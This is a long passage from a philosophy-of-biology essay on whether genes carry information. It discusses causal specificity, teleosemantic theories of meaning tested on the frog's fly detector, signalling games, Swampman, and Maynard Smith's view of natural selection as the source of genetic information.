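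Genes may still play a special causal role. Griffiths accepts that only nucleic acids serve as templates for proteins, and Sterelny and Griffiths add that cell membranes also have a role for which there seems to be no substitute. Genes and environments may also matter unequally to some traits. Ferreira Ruiz (2021), in *What is Causal Specificity About*, separates informational parity from causal parity, the view that there is no objective distinction in principle between genetic and non-genetic causes. The test card supports informational parity, but an argument for causal parity would have to examine what the causes do.

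Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry observed that DNA sequences, like sentences, can vary without limit, whereas most other things that organisms inherit have only a few alternative states. A chemical tag on a gene, for instance, mostly switches it on or off. Griffiths considers whether this difference is an objective reason to call the genome the source, and answers that the comparison is unfair. It counts every outcome that genes could produce across all states of the other factors, but only the outcomes that the other factors could produce with one genome.

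The objection is right about the counting, but it does not always remove the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 possible genomes and 10 possible states of everything else, and each of the 10,000 combinations is equally likely and produces a different organism. Crediting the genes with all 10,000 outcomes and the other factors with 10 would count the other factors twice. Mutual information avoids this, giving the genes about 10 bits and the other factors about 3.3, which add up to the total of 13.3. In this case the genes do carry more. With the two coins, however, no such division is possible, and development contains many interactions of both kinds. Even where the genes carry more information, that does not make them the purpose of the process.

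### Information from interventions

A more promising way to distinguish causes uses information theory itself. Mutual information is symmetric because it records what goes together, regardless of why. A falling barometer goes with rain because a drop in air pressure causes both, so watching the needle supplies information about the rain. Turning the needle by hand supplies none. Statisticians write do(C) for a variable C that someone has set from outside in this way, and Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use it to define the information in a cause about an effect E:

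I(do(C);E) = H(E) − H(E|do(C)).

This quantity has a direction. For example, pressing a doorbell's button makes the bell ring, but striking the bell does not press the button. In *Signals that make a difference*, Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020) apply the idea to Skyrms's account of signals and argue that his talk of information flowing through a network is in tension with a measure based on probabilities alone.

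The formula was meant to capture causal specificity, which the philosopher James Woodward had used to describe how finely a cause controls its effect. *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (Weber 2016) gives the example of a dimmer, which controls a light more finely than an ordinary switch. If all settings are equally likely, a switch carries one bit about the brightness, and a dimmer with 16 distinguishable settings carries four. DNA resembles the dimmer because the choice of bases in a stretch of 100 determines which RNA sequence a cell makes from it, so the choice carries all 200 bits of the stretch's entropy. The enzyme that copies the DNA is just as necessary, but its presence or absence determines only whether any RNA is made, so it carries at most one bit.

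The result again depends on the range of variation. *Measuring Causal Specificity* compares DNA with splicing, in which a cell cuts segments out of an RNA copy of a gene before using it to make a protein. By cutting in different places, a cell can make different proteins from one gene. The fruit-fly gene Dscam, which is active in nerve cells, has 38,016 such variants. The neurons of a single fly all have the same DNA, so within its brain DNA carries 0 bits about which variant a cell makes. Splicing carries about 15.2 bits, assuming all variants are equally common. Among some hundred genes for related proteins in vertebrates, with about 150 variants each, the two causes are nearly equal, at 6.6 bits for DNA and 7.2 for splicing.

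Weber objects that these figures cover only the variation already present. Biologists also care about changes that could easily have occurred, such as a couple of mutations within a few generations. In a protein 333 amino acids long, two changes can produce about 22 million variants, or roughly 24 bits, well above the figure for Dscam. The estimate of 24 bits is somewhat too high, because a change to one base can turn an amino acid into only about six others, but correcting for that still leaves about 21 bits. Weber argues that splicing has no comparable range of possible changes, because enzymes that recognised different cutting sites would usually have none to cut in the existing RNA.

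Weber seems right that DNA is the more specific cause over this range, but the splicing machinery is the more specific cause of the differences between one fly's neurons. A biologist who wants to know why two neurons differ needs the actual variation, while one who wants to know what a mutation could do needs the potential variation. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), scientists' interests set the aim of an explanation but do not decide which causes have the properties that serve it. On this reasonable account, DNA's specificity is objective but is not the only thing worth measuring.

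Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, criticises the measure for covering only one part of Woodward's notion. A cause can be specific because it controls many different effects, or because each of its states goes with exactly one effect and each effect with one state. A dial with four equally likely settings, two of which turn a lamp on and two off, has one bit of mutual information with the lamp. An ordinary switch has the same amount, although the lamp reveals the switch's exact setting and not the dial's. Bourrat adds another quantity, the uncertainty that remains about each variable when the other is known, which is one bit for the dial and zero for the switch. The distinction matters for genes because several DNA triplets usually stand for the same amino acid. Bourrat uses the two quantities together to separate causes that shape an outcome from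 those that merely permit it, such as a protein that triggers the growth of a whole organ. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, had found that comparing the specificity of two causes is not enough to separate the two kinds.

### Griffiths's later position

In 2001 Griffiths accepted the genetic code but put most other talk of information in biology "on a par with the claim that the planets compute their orbits." Griffiths's later work with the philosopher Karola Stotz is much friendlier to the idea. In *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, Stotz and Griffiths hold that genetic information is distinctive, and that the distinction is best explained by applying Shannon's mathematics to interventions. They start from Francis Crick's 1958 statement that information means the precise determination of sequence, either of bases in a nucleic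 acid or of amino acids in a protein. Any cause that makes a specific difference to such a sequence carries what they call Crick information.

On this definition DNA carries a great deal of information, but so do the factors that control splicing, and so does the environment, which acts through them. Stotz and Griffiths also describe ways of passing information between generations that do not depend on differences in DNA. When a mother rat licks and grooms her pups, for example, she alters the chemical tags on certain genes in their brains, which predisposes her daughters to treat their own pups the same way. Stotz and Griffiths think the information passed by non-genetic routes in modern organisms may exceed the amount in the DNA sequence alone, though they add that nothing important depends on which is larger.

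Stotz and Griffiths have therefore kept the parity thesis, which they say their definition satisfies, while giving up the strong conclusion Griffiths once drew from it. Griffiths had denied that the differences between DNA and other causes amount to a difference between informational and material causation. They now accept that biologists are justified in calling nucleic acids "informational molecules," because nucleic acids first made it practical for cells to pass on large amounts of information reliably. This claim about the history of life is compatible with other causes also carrying information.

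### Direction and purpose

Interventions restore the direction that mutual information lacks, but a cause can have a direction without having a purpose, even though a means also leads one way, to an end. The Moon's position has a one-way and finely graded effect on the height of the tides, but the Moon does not exist to raise them. Specificity does not vary with purpose either. A fuse carries at most one bit about whether a current flows, yet it has a purpose. The DNA triplet CCC specifies the amino acid proline, and Griffiths points out that it does so even in junk DNA with no history of selection, or if a biotechnologist inserted it by mistake, believing it meant leucine.

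Stotz and Griffiths distinguish proximate information, which has causal effects in a living body, from ultimate information, which they define by evolutionary purpose. Two animals may carry the same gene variant, one because selection favoured it in the animal's ancestors and the other because of a new mutation. The variant affects both bodies in the same way, but only the inherited copy has an evolutionary purpose. A variant must still make a causal difference before selection can favour it and so give it a purpose.

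The direction of causation helps even less with the claim about whole organisms, because causes in a life cycle run both ways. Altering the genes in an egg changes the hen that grows from it, and starving the hen changes how many eggs she lays, and so which genes reach the next generation. An experimenter who intervened at either stage and measured how much information the interventions carried about the other would find some in both directions. Butler's joke about the egg that does not cackle still applies with this more sophisticated measure, since causation gives no reason to treat the hen as the means and the egg as the end.

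## A frog that snaps at pellets: meaning from biological function

Interventions can show which of two variables influences the other, but they cannot show that a signal is wrong. Biologists who treat signals as messages assume that signals can be wrong. Teleosemantics tries to explain error through biological function, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. For about forty years, its defenders and critics have tested their theories on a frog that shoots out its tongue at passing flies and also at lead pellets. Whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet depends on what the signal in its brain means, and the theories differ on what it means.

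### What the frog's eye detects

Philosophers took the frog example from neuroscience. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the optic nerve. They placed each frog facing a grey metal hemisphere and used magnets to slide objects over the hemisphere's inner surface. Earlier researchers had relied on small spots of light, but this team also used things a frog would eat or flee from. They found four main groups of fibres, sensitive to sharp edges, to small dark objects with curved outlines, to moving edges and to dimming light.

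The fibres sensitive to small dark objects do not respond to the straight edge of a large dark shape, or when the lights go on or off. When Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, these fibres did not respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers."

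That name goes beyond the recordings, which were made with an object on a magnet and no bug present. The same paper notes that a frog will starve among motionless food and will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect or a worm. The name rests on the experimenters' stated assumption that the purpose of a frog's vision is to get it food and help it avoid predators.

Correlation alone would not justify the name. Suppose that nine in ten of the small dark things that move past a frog are insects. When the fibre fires, there is then a 90% chance that the cause is an insect, and a pellet is among the other 10%. These figures give no reason to call the insect the right cause and the pellet the wrong one.

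### Certainty leaves no room for error

The philosopher Fred Dretske made the best-known attempt to get from Shannon's theory to meaning in a 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Shannon's measures are averages over many signals, whereas Dretske wanted to know what one particular signal conveys. In Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the definition is that a signal r carries the information that s is F when

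P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, there is certain to be some.

Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that an object is small and 0.91 probable that it is dark, but only 0.82 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, information would be lost in copying. If each of two links in a chain is 91% reliable, each meets the 0.9 threshold, but the whole chain may be only about 83% reliable. Third, Dretske thought that information should be able to give us knowledge, and a probability of 0.94 does not. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does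 not know, before looking, that it is red.

It follows that false information is not information, just as, in Dretske's comparison, a decoy duck is not a duck. This suits a theory of knowledge, but it means that a signal can never be mistaken. If a pellet can set off the frog's detector, the detector's firing does not guarantee a fly, so it does not carry the information that a fly is there. At most it carries the information that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true of the pellet. If a flickering shadow can also set off the detector, the content widens to "a small dark moving thing or a shadow." Anything we might call an error becomes part of what the signal is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who raised this objection against many theories, called it the disjunction problem.

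Dretske knew that beliefs, unlike information, can be false. In his 1981 book, he identified a belief's content with the information that a brain structure had developed, through learning, to carry. A later instance of that structure may fail to carry the information, and the belief is then false. So even in this version, error was possible because the structure had acquired a role.

Other critics thought the requirement of certainty too strict for any real signal. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, made this his central objection to a book he otherwise admired. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, gives the example of a doorbell. Children sometimes ring and run away, so the bell never makes a visitor certain. Dretske defended the requirement by arguing that any measurement takes some conditions for granted, just as people call a room empty without counting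 the dust. But children at the door are too common to ignore. Scarantino proposes instead that a signal carries information about whatever it makes more or less probable, given some background data. This fits doorbells and frogs much better, but it still does not allow a signal to be wrong. The firing of the fibre raises the probability of a fly even when the object is a pellet.

### From correlation to function

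From 1986 Dretske built the idea of function into the theory more explicitly. In his terms, a state "indicates" something if it carries information about it in the strict sense, and a representation is a state that has the *function* of indicating something. A broken fuel gauge still has the function of indicating the petrol level, so it can misrepresent that level.

Dretske tested this on certain marine bacteria, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) sets out in detail. Oxygen harms these bacteria, and tiny magnets inside them pull them along the Earth's magnetic field, down into sediment that contains little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their death. This looks like a mistake in nature, but only if the function of the magnets is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. If it is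 to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Selection favoured the magnets because they indicated oxygen-free sediment by indicating the field's direction, so the history seems to support either description.

The frog's detector raises the same difficulty, because it indicated food by indicating small dark moving things. Dretske responded by requiring learning. If an animal can always learn new cues for the same thing, no fixed list of cues accounts for its response, and the only constant is the thing itself. On this version, a frog with a purely innate detector represents nothing definite. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement, which reopened the question. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Indication and adaptation* (1992) concludes that the attempt to combine correlation and function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better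 theory.

Dretske's strict notion of indicating raises a further difficulty, because a signal indicates a fly only if it makes the presence of a fly certain. If pellets, seeds or specks of dirt sometimes set off the detectors of ancestral frogs, those detectors never indicated flies, and selection cannot have kept them for doing so.

Ruth Millikan avoided this by asking what happens after the signal. In her account, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that evolved, or learned, to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue. The signal means whatever it had to correspond to on the past occasions when the consumer did its job and so helped to keep mechanisms of its kind in existence. The tongue mechanism's job is to supply food, and it succeeded when there was food where the tongue landed.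 The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. The signal does not have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough for the frogs to benefit.

Millikan's account also covers signals that no animal has used before. Honeybees returning to the hive perform a dance in which the length and direction of one movement, the waggle run, vary with the distance and direction of nectar. Selection favoured the whole system of matching dances to places because it led other bees to food, so a dance for a spot that no bee has visited already has meaning.

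Karen Neander looked instead at the system that produces the signal. In Neander's account, a visual system responds to something when that thing causes it to change its state, and a signal represents whatever selection favoured the system for responding to in that way. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nourishment, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. A pellet fits that description, so the signal is accurate even though the pellet is not food. The signal can still be wrong, since frogs with damage to a region of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

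Neander also had to explain why the signal is not about the light that reaches the eye, since the system responds to that too. She answered that selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

David Papineau, who developed a theory close to Millikan's at about the same time, gives a slightly different verdict on the frog. In Papineau (2016), *Teleosemantics*, the signal means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction. The accounts compare as follows:

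| Account | What settles the meaning | What the frog's signal means | Is the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1981 | What is certain, given the signal | Something small, dark and moving | No, and no signal can be |
| Dretske, from 1986 | What the signal has the function of indicating | Unsettled without learning | Unsettled |
| Millikan | What the consumer needed in order to do its job | Frog food | Yes |
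| Papineau | What makes the resulting behaviour achieve its specific function | A flying insect | Yes |
| Neander | What selection favoured the producer for responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No, but other mistakes are possible |

### A call that is usually wrong

Accounts that base a signal's meaning on how its consumer uses it allow the signal to mean something that is seldom there. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported in 1980 that the monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into trees, to the eagle call by looking up and to the snake call by looking down. Papineau supposes, without claiming this of real vervets, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes.

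Such a system could easily evolve. Suppose an eagle is nearby at one moment in a thousand, and the monkeys always call when there is one but also call at 1.9% of other moments. In 100,000 moments there will be 100 correct calls and about 1,900 false ones, so only one call in twenty is correct. If looking up lowers a monkey's fitness by one unit and a timely warning prevents a loss of 200, responding to twenty calls will use up 20 units and prevent a loss of 200, so a monkey that ignored the calls would do worse.

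The call is still correlated with eagles in Shannon's sense, because it raises the chance of an eagle from 0.1% to 5%. But nineteen times out of twenty there is no eagle, and if the call's meaning were whatever usually causes it, it would mean "cloud". Papineau holds that it means "eagle" because looking up helps only when an eagle is there, and that benefit explains why the call exists. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, although almost all of them die without doing so.

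A common objection is that evolution rewards useful signals, whether or not they are true. Papineau considers the tendency, apparently common among psychologically healthy people, to overestimate one's social standing. Perhaps this belief is useful because it is false, since it makes people more enterprising. Papineau replies that a belief can have two functions, just as a large earlobe can help with both hearing and losing heat. One function is to keep up morale. The other, which fixes the belief's meaning, is to guide action towards whatever the believer wants, and for that the belief has to be true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money, confident of winning, will not get the money if they are wrong about how popular they are.

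### Signalling games

Game theory offers a way to study such systems with exact probabilities and payoffs. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in the 1969 book *Convention* to explain how signs get their meanings without a prior agreement in words. Lewis started from codes like the one behind Paul Revere's lanterns, where one light meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). In a signalling game, the sender sees the state of the world but can act only by giving signals, and the receiver, who sees only the signals, chooses an act that brings a payoff to both.

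Lewis assumed rational players who understood their situation. Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the model also applies to monkeys and bacteria. In the simplest game there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and each state has one act that benefits the players. The sender and receiver each have four possible rules, which makes sixteen combinations. In two of these the receiver always performs the right act, and they differ only in which signal goes with which state. A player who departs from either arrangement alone does worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biological information reports that evolving players in this game always end up with one of the two. When one state is much more likely than the other, however, they may settle on ignoring signals and always performing the act that suits the more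 common state.

Skyrms's measure of content, which records how far a signal shifts the probability of each state, takes the form of a list with one entry per state:

log2 [P(state | signal) / P(state)].

For a signal that the sender gives only in the first and third of four equally likely states, the list is (1, −∞, 1, −∞), since log2 2 = 1 and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the sender also gives the signal one time in ten when the state is 2, the list becomes approximately (0.93, −2.39, 0.93, −∞). The signal now makes state 2 much less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a signal sent by mistake in state 2 is not false. Birch set out to solve this problem in *Propositional content in signalling systems*.

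The measure also ignores what the receiver does. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, point out that a signal would have the same content by this measure if the receiver always chose the worst possible act. They therefore distinguish informational content, which is how probable the signal makes each state, from functional content, which is how much each state contributes to keeping the signalling going. The baseline for functional content is what each player would earn if the receiver made the best choice available without signals. A state counts only if both players do better than this baseline when the sender gives the signal in that state. Its weight depends on how much better they do and how often.

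One of their examples has three equally likely states but only two signals. Sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender gives signal A in states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with act 1. In state 3 the sender gives signal B, and the receiver responds with act 3. Signal A makes states 1 and 2 equally probable, so its informational content is "state 1 or state 2." Without signals, the best policy is always to perform act 3, which earns 4 on average. Responding to signal A with act 1 earns 7 in state 1 but only 4 in state 2, which is no better than that average, so the signal's functional content is only "state 1."

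If the payoff for act 1 in state 2 rises from 4 to 5, the baseline is still 4, so state 1 contributes a gain of 3 and state 2 a gain of 1. The functional content becomes three parts state 1 to one part state 2, although every probability is the same as before. The definition is also awkward because, with the original payoffs, signal A is strictly false whenever state 2 occurs, even though both players are doing as well as two signals allow. Shea and colleagues offer their formula as provisional.

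Functional content explains lying better than informational content does. Suppose males display to females, who gain from mating with a high-quality male and lose from mating with a low-quality one. Displaying is a greater burden for low-quality males. In one stable arrangement, every high-quality male displays and some low-quality males do too, so a displaying male is equally likely to be high or low quality. A female who sees the display accepts half the time. The display's informational content is this even chance, which is true of any displaying male. Its functional content is "high quality," because only matings with high-quality males benefit both sides and so sustain the system. A low-quality male who displays therefore sends a false signal, and if the female accepts him, Shea and colleagues call it deception. Biologists who say that such males "lie" are assuming something like functional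 content, whether or not they define it.

### Fly, food or black dot

Fodor objected in 1990 that functions are too vague to fix a meaning. Suppose that in some pond every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. Frogs that snap at flies then do exactly as well as frogs that snap at small dark moving things, because they are the same frogs. Fodor concluded that the history of selection cannot show whether the detector was for flies or for small dark moving things.

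Papineau replies that the signal's meaning depends on the condition under which snapping succeeds. A frog gains nothing from a speck of dirt, so the signal is about insects. But a frog also gains nothing from an insect that it fails to swallow or cannot digest, and it gains nothing in evolutionary terms unless it reproduces. By this reasoning, the signal might equally well mean "stomach filler," "source of nutrients" or "reproduction enhancer."

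To stop this slide from one effect to the next, Papineau uses an idea from Neander's earlier work, the specific function of a part, meaning the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's specific function is pumping, because a heart that pumps normally is not malfunctioning when the lungs fail to put oxygen into the blood. Likewise, a frog's prey-catching system has done its job if the frog catches a fly but cannot digest it. This reasoning led Papineau to abandon his earlier view that the content of the frog's signal is indeterminate. It also counts against the claim that every part of an organism is really for spreading genes, since reproduction is the one effect that all the parts share and so is not specific to any of them.

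Critics have found cases that Neander's theory and Millikan's each handle badly. One objection to Millikan is that a fly does a frog no good if it carries a disease or a hungry crow is nearby, so the frog's signal ought to mean "uninfected food, with no crow about." Millikan replies that the visual system picks up nothing that carries information about crows or infections, so it cannot have the function of matching its signals to them. This reply works for the crow, whose presence has nothing to do with how a fly looks. It works less well for infection, because if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving thing is evidence of healthy food just as it is evidence of food.

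The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a stranger case. The kimu are simple creatures hunted at dawn by the snorf, which cannot climb hills. A mutation makes some kimu sensitive to red and attracted to it. They climb hills to see the sunrise, escape the snorf and leave more offspring. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them means that no snorf are nearby. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu would run towards a red flag surrounded by snorf. Papineau answers that the meaning depends on what else the kimu use their vision for. If it also guided them to apples and away from blood, its states would represent red, since that is what all these uses have in common. If it only gets them out of the valley, "no snorf here" is a reasonable description. On Neander's theory, the state means "red" in either case, which seems closer to how scientists describe sensory systems. However,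 her theory is harder to extend to thoughts about things that cannot cause them, such as tomorrow.

Other philosophers have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar thinks the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving food." Manolo Martínez thinks it is about the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, in this case flies. Karl Bergman accepts that the signal's meaning is somewhat indeterminate, but he compares this to ordinary vagueness and does not expect it to extend to human thought. Marc Artiga writes in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that there seems to be a consensus that none of the many solutions is convincing.

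Part of the disagreement may come from expecting one description to answer two questions. A neuroscientist explaining why the fibre fires needs "small, dark and moving," because those features make it fire. An ecologist explaining why frogs have such fibres needs "food." Both descriptions pick out a real step in the process that selection favoured, so choosing between them is not just a matter of preference. If it were, teleosemantics would have a serious problem. On either description, a large dark shape looming over the pond is not what the signal is for.

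### Swampman

The other famous objection concerns history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, known as Swampman, walks away, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from a history of selection, its heart has no function, and on most teleosemantic theories its thoughts are not about anything. Most people find that conclusion hard to believe.

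Millikan and Neander accept the conclusion. They think the intuition about Swampman may be wrong, just as it was natural but mistaken in 1700 to think that there could be water that was not H2O. In the real world, anything as intricate as an eye has a history that gives it a function, so people rightly infer the function from the intricacy. The inference misleads them only in a case that never arises. This reply is less convincing for consciousness. If Swampman has a sensation of red, something presumably seems red to him, and that looks like a state that is about something. Defenders have to deny either that he has the sensation or that it represents anything.

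Papineau concedes more, admitting that the theory would be false if a Swampman really existed. But he takes teleosemantics to be a discovery about what representation consists of in the actual world, where everything that represents has a history of selection. An imaginary Swampman is therefore no more relevant to it than an imaginary form of water is to chemistry. He also argues that dropping history from the account would achieve nothing, just as it would achieve nothing to insist that a watch need not have been made to tell the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that a theory claiming to say what representation *is* cannot allow even the possibility of representation without history.

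Some philosophers define function without reference to history. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, and for Gualtiero Piccinini functions are regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. Swampman could then have functions, although Nanay's theory in particular has met heavy criticism. The example seems to show that selection explains why creatures with meaningful states exist better than it explains what it is to have such a state. Theories that leave out history still need something that a signal is useful for. If Swampman is thirsty and believes that there is water in the jug, his belief is true when acting on it gets him a drink.

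### Function comes before meaning

Every account here that allows for error starts with a function, or at least a payoff, and derives a signal's meaning from it. The eagle call means "eagle" because it helps monkeys to escape from eagles, and Shea and colleagues cannot calculate functional content until they know what each act is worth in each state. Someone who thinks that life exists for the sake of information therefore cannot infer that purpose from the meanings of signals, such as those in the frog's optic nerve or the monkeys' calls, without arguing in a circle. The same applies to genes, to which Maynard Smith later extended this approach.

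Some parts of organisms do exist to carry information. Neander's theory in particular implies this, since selection favoured the frog's visual system for responding to what was in front of it. Stephen Mann goes further and argues that the amount of information in a signal bears on its meaning, which many philosophers deny. But his interpretation of Shannon's theory is itself functional, and the frog's detectors carry information because doing so helped frogs to feed. A mutant frog whose eyes registered every passing insect but whose tongue never moved would have as much correlational information about flies as a normal frog, but it would starve, and selection would not preserve its detectors.

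## Maynard Smith: natural selection as the author of genetic information

Teleosemantics started as a theory about minds and animal signals, and John Maynard Smith was among the first to apply it to genes. According to Griffiths, he told a congress in 1996 that biologists' talk of information could be understood "more or less in the spirit of information theory." In *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000), he abandoned this defence. Diets carry correlational information as much as genes do, so he looked for a sense of the word that would apply only to genes.

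He thought biologists had good reasons to treat the two kinds of cause differently. Offspring usually inherit differences due to genes but not those due to diet or upbringing, and evolution consists of changes in what they inherit. So he proposed a stricter condition for biology, that A carries information about B only if A has the form it does *because* it carries that information.

A dark cloud and a weather forecast both help people to predict rain. The cloud would be just as dark if nobody could predict anything from it, whereas a forecaster chose the words of the forecast in order to convey something about the weather. Maynard Smith's claim is that biologists use "information" in the forecast's sense. (The printed conclusion says "the former kind," which would be the cloud's. But the same sentence adds that this kind implies intentionality, the philosophers' term for being about something,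 and he had just denied that the cloud has it.)

No person wrote the genes, so Maynard Smith needed something else that could give a sequence its form because of its effects, and he argued that natural selection does this. This requirement rules out most environmental causes as sources of information. A famine stunts children, but it did not come about because famines stunt children. Maynard Smith classes changes in the environment as noise and attributes even useful responses to them to genes. Strong sunlight darkens human skin, for example, because people inherit a mechanism that makes pigment in sunlight, and selection produced that mechanism.

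### A program that nobody wrote

In the game of Fox and Geese, four geese try to corner a fox on a draughts board. An engineer who wants a program to play the geese might write a few rules, such as staying in line, leaving no gaps and keeping opposite the fox. A string of binary digits sets the details of each rule and its weight in choosing the next move. The engineer starts with many random strings, lets each play against a competent fox, keeps the most successful ones and copies them with a few random changes. This procedure is called a genetic algorithm, and after enough rounds it produces a string that beats any fox.

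If the engineer had written that string directly, nobody would object to saying that it contained instructions. Maynard Smith argues that the evolved string deserves the same description, because someone who saw only the string and its moves could not tell how it had come about. But this argument also covers a string that arose by chance. If the string had 20 digits, about one random string in a million would already be the winner before any selection, and nobody could tell that one apart either. Yet on his own definition the lucky string carries no information, since its effects do not explain its form. His case for evolved information therefore has to rest on the string's history, not on its resemblance to a designed one.

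The comparison also has a weakness concerning purpose. The engineer chose the game and decided that winning should count, so the string is for winning partly because the engineer wants it to win. Maynard Smith thought it unimportant that survival and reproduction take the place of winning in evolution, and it is unimportant for explaining how a sequence acquires its form. But nobody decided that survival should count, so a gene can have a selected function but not an assigned purpose.

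Maynard Smith used the same idea to answer the philosophers Martin Mahner and Mario Bunge, who had objected that DNA cannot belong to a communication system because nothing encodes the message. He replied that the first coder of a telegram is the person who turns a meaning into words, and that in biology "the coder is natural selection," which picks a sequence that specifies a useful protein out of the many possible sequences.

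He also estimated how much selection this would take. If removing half a population counts as one bit, then fixing one base out of four takes two bits, and a genome of three billion bases needs six billion. He allowed five billion years at an average of 20 generations a year, since most of our ancestors were microbes, and concluded that selection has had time to program the genome ten times over. This implies about 0.6 bits per generation, as if selection removed a third of every generation, which is a large loss. Still, the estimate answers critics who say there has not been enough time without saying how much would be enough.

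### Arbitrary signals and an eye on a leg

Maynard Smith also pointed out that genetic signals are arbitrary, as words are. The DNA triplet CAC stands for the amino acid histidine, but he saw no chemical reason why it should not stand for glycine. Small RNA molecules and the enzymes that attach amino acids to them determine which amino acid each triplet stands for, so changing them would change the code. Mutations sometimes do change them, with lethal results.

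He found the same feature, which Jacques Monod had called "gratuity," in the way cells switch genes on and off. In the bacteria Monod studied, a protein sits on the genes for digesting lactose and keeps them off. Lactose attaches to another part of this protein and changes its shape, so the protein lets go of the DNA. Because the protein has separate sites for the sugar and the gene, almost any small molecule could in principle have controlled almost any gene.

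Maynard Smith's most striking example is an experiment that Halder, Callaerts and Gehring published in 1995. Mice with two damaged copies of a certain gene develop without eyes. The researchers put the normal mouse gene into fruit flies and activated it in various parts of the developing body. When it was active in a leg, an eye grew there, and it was a fly's compound eye rather than a mouse's. (Maynard Smith calls the gene *eyeless*, which is strictly the name of the fly's version; the mouse's is usually known as *Pax6*.)

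Maynard Smith took the experiment to show that the gene sends a signal, "make an eye here," by switching on the fly's own genes for building eyes. Those genes respond because their receptor sequences evolved to do so. An enzyme acts on its target through ordinary chemistry, and nothing has evolved to receive a message from it. He therefore concluded that genes and regulatory proteins carry information but enzymes do not. Words change readily, yet this signal has survived for some 500 million years. He explained this by the gene's position at the top of a hierarchy, where any change would disturb everything below it.

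The experiment shows that the gene works as a switch and that the result depends on the tissue receiving it, but arbitrariness doesn't settle whether the switch has a meaning. Godfrey-Smith objects that any causal relation looks arbitrary if it runs through enough intermediate steps. Each step between a triplet and its amino acid is ordinary chemistry, and the connection is surprising only if we skip the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a partial defence by Ulrich Stegmann, who thinks the code is arbitrary in a narrower sense: a triplet needs certain chemical properties to specify an amino acid, but no principle of chemistry determines which. He does not think it follows that genes have semantic information.

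Godfrey-Smith described an imaginary world in which proteins copy themselves directly, using connector molecules with two similar ends, so that no code links one kind of molecule to another. Maynard Smith agreed that such a world was conceivable and held that information would matter there just as much. This suggests that his concept of information did not require arbitrariness. If so, selection is what makes genes informational in his account.

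### Methylation, microbes and ant colonies

Griffiths argues that the parity thesis also holds for function-based information, because selection has shaped much more than genes. One of his examples is methylation, the chemical tagging that switches genes off. Cells copy the pattern when they divide, and parents often add patterns to their eggs or sperm, apparently to influence their offspring.

Other examples involve inheritance beyond the organism's own DNA. In the aphid *Colophina arma*, certain castes have a growth spurt that depends on chemicals made by microbes, and only those castes inherit the microbes. Even genetically similar fire ant colonies differ in their organisation and in the build of their queens, because each colony maintains its own culture of pheromones. When researchers moved eggs between colonies, the resulting queens went on to found colonies with the culture that had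 raised them. If selection favoured these arrangements for their effects, the microbes and pheromones carry information by Maynard Smith's definition.

One reply is that such things do not persist long enough for selection to improve them, but Griffiths answers that some last for evolutionarily significant periods. Maynard Smith, replying to his critics, proposed instead that a signal is symbolic when it acts through an "evolved receptor," which selection has equipped to respond to it in one of many possible ways. But some parasitic finches lay their eggs in the nests of whichever species raised them. Their imprinting mechanism is an evolved receptor, and the cue it responds to is not a DNA sequence.

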